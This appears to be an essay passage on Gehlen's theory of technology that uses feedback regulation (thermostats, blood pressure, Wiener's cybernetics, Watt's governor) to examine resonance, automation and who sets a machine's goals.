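A machine can take over the control of a task only if it can correct its own errors. Gehlen explains how it can do this by using control engineering's distinction between steering (*Steuerung*) and regulation (*Regelung*). In steering, commands from outside change what a system does without reference to the result. His example is a car. In regulation, a system adjusts what it does according to its own measured result. His example is a hot-water tank with a thermometer that turns the heating current on or off according to the water's temperature.

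Suppose the water in a tank starts at 60 °C and loses 3 degrees a minute. One heater is preset to add 2 degrees a minute, whatever the water's temperature. Another has a sensor that measures the temperature once a minute. If the reading is below 60, this heater adds 5 degrees over the next minute. Otherwise it stays off.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset heater (°C) | 60 | 59 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 50 |
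| Heater with sensor (°C) | 60 | 57 | 59 | 61 | 58 | 60 | 60 |

An owner who knew the exact loss could preset the first heater to 3 degrees a minute and keep the water at exactly 60 °C, which is steadier than the heater with the sensor. But this works only while the loss stays the same. If the room gets colder and the loss rises to 4 degrees a minute, the water cools to 50 °C in ten minutes. The heater with the sensor keeps it between 56 and 60 °C without anyone adjusting it.

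Whether a system counts as steered or regulated depends on where one draws its boundary. A car in 1957 could not detect that it was drifting towards a ditch, but its driver could and turned the wheel, so the car and driver together formed a regulated system. When Gehlen says that a self-steering car is technically conceivable, he means a car that detects and corrects its own drift, which in his own terms would be a self-regulating car.

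### How the body regulates blood pressure

Gehlen points out that many processes inside the body have the same closed form. His main example is blood pressure, which he takes from a paper by the physiologist Richard Wagner. The loop works as follows:

1. The pressure rises in the aorta, the main artery leading from the heart, and stretches its wall.
2. Nerve endings in the wall respond to the stretching and send signals to a centre in the medulla oblongata, where the brain meets the spinal cord.
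3. The signals inhibit this centre, which otherwise keeps the walls of the smaller blood vessels tense.
4. These vessels widen, so more blood flows out of the aorta and the pressure there falls.
5. The nerve endings now send weaker signals, the vessels narrow again and the pressure rises.

Gehlen concludes that blood pressure swings rhythmically around a mean. Wagner's *Über Regulationen im lebenden Organismus* (1950) compares the nerve endings to pressure gauges and the steady pressure to the voltage that a power station maintains however much electricity its customers use. Because the pressure stays steady, each organ can get more blood by widening its own vessels. Similarly, when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, sensors trigger deeper and faster breathing, which clears the excess and so removes the stimulus.

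### Is all meaningful action a feedback loop?

The circle of action is a loop of this kind. Schmidt held that every meaningful human expression, including speech, has this form. Gehlen supports this view by citing the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name. Wiener described feedback as a very general feature of behaviour, in which the success or failure of an action influences later actions. Gehlen used Wiener's popular book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. According to Bissell (2017), it came out in German in 1952 and the more technical *Cybernetics* in 1963.

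Good evidence supports the claim about speech. When experimenters play people's voices back to them through headphones with a delay of about a fifth of a second, many begin to stammer or slur their words. However, people who lose their hearing as adults can usually keep speaking intelligibly for years, so they do not need to hear every word to produce the next.

Some purposeful movements are too fast to correct. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, gives the example of a frog striking at a fly. The strike is probably over before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Similarly, once a darts player has released the dart, she can correct only her next throw. Schmidt's claim therefore holds for darts if the feedback loop includes later throws, but then it means little more than that people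 learn from their results.

A closed feedback loop cannot be what makes an action meaningful, because a thermostat has one and expresses nothing. A speaker can hear that she has mispronounced a word, but she has to look at her listeners to find out whether her joke was funny.

### Sameness of form and its limits

Gehlen calls the circle of action, the body's regulation and the technical control loop isomorphic, meaning that they share the same form although their parts differ fundamentally. In a standard example from physics, the same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit. A solution for one therefore also works for the other, but it does not explain what electricity is.

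Gehlen likewise rejects the idea that the control loop has given people an insight into life and shown it to be mechanical. He thinks they are as far as ever from a synthesis of life. They can move some very important life processes into the outside world, in soulless form, but not others, such as cell division, which has no technical copy. The point about cell division is weaker than the rest because it depends on the state of technology. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann had already outlined how an automaton could build a copy of itself from a stock of parts. If someone built one, Gehlen would have to withdraw his example, but he could still argue that two things with the same form can differ in kind.

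Wagner was less cautious. Liggieri and Tamborini quote his statement that life began where regulation had set in. The statement is on the last page of the paper that Gehlen used for his physiology, so Gehlen accepted Wagner's account of the body without adopting this conclusion. The conclusion is doubtful, since a hot-water tank regulates its temperature and is not alive.

*The Birth of Cybernetics* credits the 1943 paper with erasing the difference between machines, animals and humans, but the paper does this only in how it classifies behaviour. Von Herrmann rightly stresses that it does not assume they are the same in nature. Rosenblueth and colleagues find "deep differences" when they compare how organisms and machines work inside. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines mainly of metal. A television receiver of the time scanned an image point by point, about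 20 million times a second, while a human eye takes in the whole scene at once with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods.

They are nevertheless bolder than Gehlen about the future. They report finding no qualitative difference between organisms and machines so far, and imagine engineers one day building robots with a structure like a mammal's. Gehlen treats the difference between living and lifeless parts as fundamental, but does not explain why better chemistry could never remove it.

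Even a similarity of form between machines and bodies can be useful. Rosenblueth and two colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light. If it turns too far each time it corrects its course, its swings grow until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, have a similar difficulty when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. The hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The three therefore suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

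Gehlen welcomed such exchanges, in which people try out one field's questions and theories in another, and he expected engineering, physiology, biology, psychology and sociology to take part. But he thought it was probably too early for cybernetics to be an independent science. In the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener considered the role of feedback in engineering and biology well established. Both judgements have held up fairly well. Feedback became a standard idea in many fields, but few universities kept a department of cybernetics.

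### Did engineers copy life without knowing it?

Gehlen claims that modern engineers developed their regulators without knowing that they resembled biological processes, and that the likeness became clear only afterwards. He infers that a drive led the engineers to create models of life processes unconsciously. This is his main link between feedback and the pre-rational motive for technology.

The history of early regulators supports Gehlen. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces feedback to ancient devices that controlled the level of a liquid. The American Society for Cybernetics dates James Watt's perfected governor for the steam engine to 1788. Watt did not need a theory of the body to build it. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down.

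By the twentieth century, however, some engineers knew about the likeness between feedback in machines and in the body. Monoskop's *Hermann Schmidt* lists a lecture that Schmidt gave in October 1940 at a VDI conference on regulation as a basic problem of technology and biology. Bissell also describes early German research on feedback in the pupil of the eye, which narrows in bright light and so reduces the light that reaches the retina. Engineers who built regulators in the 1950s could have read about this work.

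Even where the machine came first, its likeness to the body does not show that a drive was involved. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water, and neither copied the other. Similarly, anything that has to keep a quantity steady against unpredictable disturbances does better if it measures the quantity and corrects it. Watt had to keep engine speed steady, just as the body has to regulate blood pressure.

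Rosenblueth and colleagues also find it unsurprising that some machines behave like organisms, since animals show many kinds of behaviour. They add that engineers often succeed by not copying living things, and ask the reader to imagine locomotives with legs. Anyone who attributes technology to an unconscious drive to model life would have to explain why engineers chose a feedback loop for the governor but wheels for the locomotive, whereas the demands of each task explain both choices.

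### The clock and the thermostat

Gehlen describes resonance as a response to repetition. Feedback is different, although the word "circle" fits both. In a regulator, information about the result returns to the process that produced it, whereas the hand of a clock returns to the same place.

An ordinary clock repeats without correcting itself. If it loses five minutes a day, it will go on losing them until somebody adjusts it. Rosenblueth and colleagues call a clock orderly but not purposeful, because it moves towards no final condition. A thermostat corrects itself, but the tank shows no visible rhythm. Some timepieces both repeat and correct themselves. The American Society for Cybernetics mentions a feedback system that the watchmaker Breguet used to synchronize pocket watches in 1793, although the feedback there corrects a rhythm that the watch already has.

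Feedback can produce a rhythm. The water in the table goes through the same temperatures every five minutes, and the blood pressure in Gehlen's example swings about its mean. But the water temperature cycles only because the heater is either fully on or fully off. A heater with variable output would settle at an output of 3 degrees a minute, and the temperature would stay constant. Blood pressure does show slow waves, about one every ten seconds, which many physiologists attribute to delays in the loop, but people do not feel them. In the patient with the glass of water, the rhythm is a sign that the feedback has failed. In general, a regulator that keeps something steadier produces less visible rhythm.

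Gehlen could reply that the circle of action includes both repetition and correction. He describes it as running from the object through hand and eye back to the object, closing and constantly repeating itself. A carpenter driving a nail strikes at a steady pace, like a clock, and adjusts each blow to the angle of the nail, as a thermostat adjusts heating to the temperature.

This narrows the gap but does not close it. Resonance requires people to respond to the likeness, even if they cannot say what it is. They can see and hear that a clock is regular, but the likeness between a carpenter and a thermostat is much harder to notice, and Gehlen himself says that engineers had missed it. A thermostat also attracts hardly any attention, although it regulates itself all day. If an unconscious resonance led people to invent it, one would expect them to enjoy watching it.

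Gehlen suggests another connection through magic, writing that magicians already had in mind something like a great automatism, which people readjust once they learn where it has been disturbed. In terms of feedback, an eclipse or a drought is the measured error and the ritual is the correction. The comparison is ingenious and combines rhythm with regulation, but it shows only that people want the seasons to be regular, which their dependence on the harvest is enough to explain.

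Self-correcting machines can fascinate people when the correction is visible. Von Herrmann describes a small three-wheeled cart that Henry Singleton, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed for demonstrations in the late 1940s. It had photocells and two feedback circuits, and could either head for a light like a moth or flee from it like a bedbug. People easily compare the cart to an insect because its movement seems purposeful. This suggests a better version of Gehlen's theory, in which people respond to apparent purpose. But that version would not explain the appeal of clocks and the perpetual motion machine, which are among his main examples.

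### Who sets the target?

A thermostat keeps water at 60 °C because somebody has set it to 60. In the circle of action, the person who corrects the movement usually also decides what counts as success. Automation separates these roles, because the machine makes the corrections but its target still has to come from outside it.

Schmidt holds that the automaton's purpose comes from people, since it achieves "the purpose we have set ourselves". Liggieri adds that Schmidt, alluding to Kant, regarded the human being as the "absolute end" of a free action, although not its absolute beginning.

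Schmidt's answer assumes that people know what they want before they start, but they often find out by doing the work. A cook who tastes her soup may decide that it should be sour rather than sweet, which changes the target as well as the recipe. A machine that follows a fixed recipe can reach the target every time without anyone discovering a better one. Schmidt's answer also leaves open who sets the purpose, since the "we" who want an aircraft to steer itself may not include its passengers.

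Hassan (2015) takes a much darker view in *Our Post-modern Vanity*. He argues that the circle of action gave early humans the ability to reflect on themselves, and that networked computers now exclude people from that circle. In his account, the search for efficiency and profit drives this exclusion, and people who lose their active part in technology become isolated and preoccupied with themselves. His examples include the self-driving car, whose designers treat the driver as the "weak link".

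Hassan also thinks that automation weakens resonance, which is nearly the opposite of Gehlen's view. For Gehlen, machines that run by themselves completely fulfil the fascination with automatism, so more automation should mean more resonance. They disagree partly because Hassan identifies resonance with Wiener's feedback, in which people act and respond to the results, while Gehlen introduces resonance and feedback separately. People can be fascinated by a machine they have no part in controlling, as the visitors to Bessler's wheel were.

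The evidence for Hassan's larger claim is thin. He points to the decline of collective politics and to people who live alone, but these trends have many possible causes, including longer lives and weaker trade unions. Another of his examples, the "quantified self" movement, partly contradicts him. Its members measure their sleep, heartbeat and exercise and change their habits in response, so they are still acting and correcting themselves. But they may have given up choosing their own targets. The goal of 10,000 steps a day, for instance, goes back to the name of a Japanese pedometer sold in the 1960s.

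Several people share the choice of a self-driving car's targets. The passenger chooses the destination, legislators set the speed limit, and engineers decide how much room to leave a cyclist. For Gehlen, such a car was only a technical possibility, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. These passengers no longer make the many small decisions about caution and courtesy that drivers make on the way.

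Schmidt's answer fits mathematics better, because there people can state the goal exactly without specifying how to reach it. Gehlen's remark about computers as a source of new mathematics came from the mathematician Alwin Walther. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The computer checked more cases than anyone could have checked by hand. AI systems now also find proofs themselves, while mathematicians still supply many of the conjectures.
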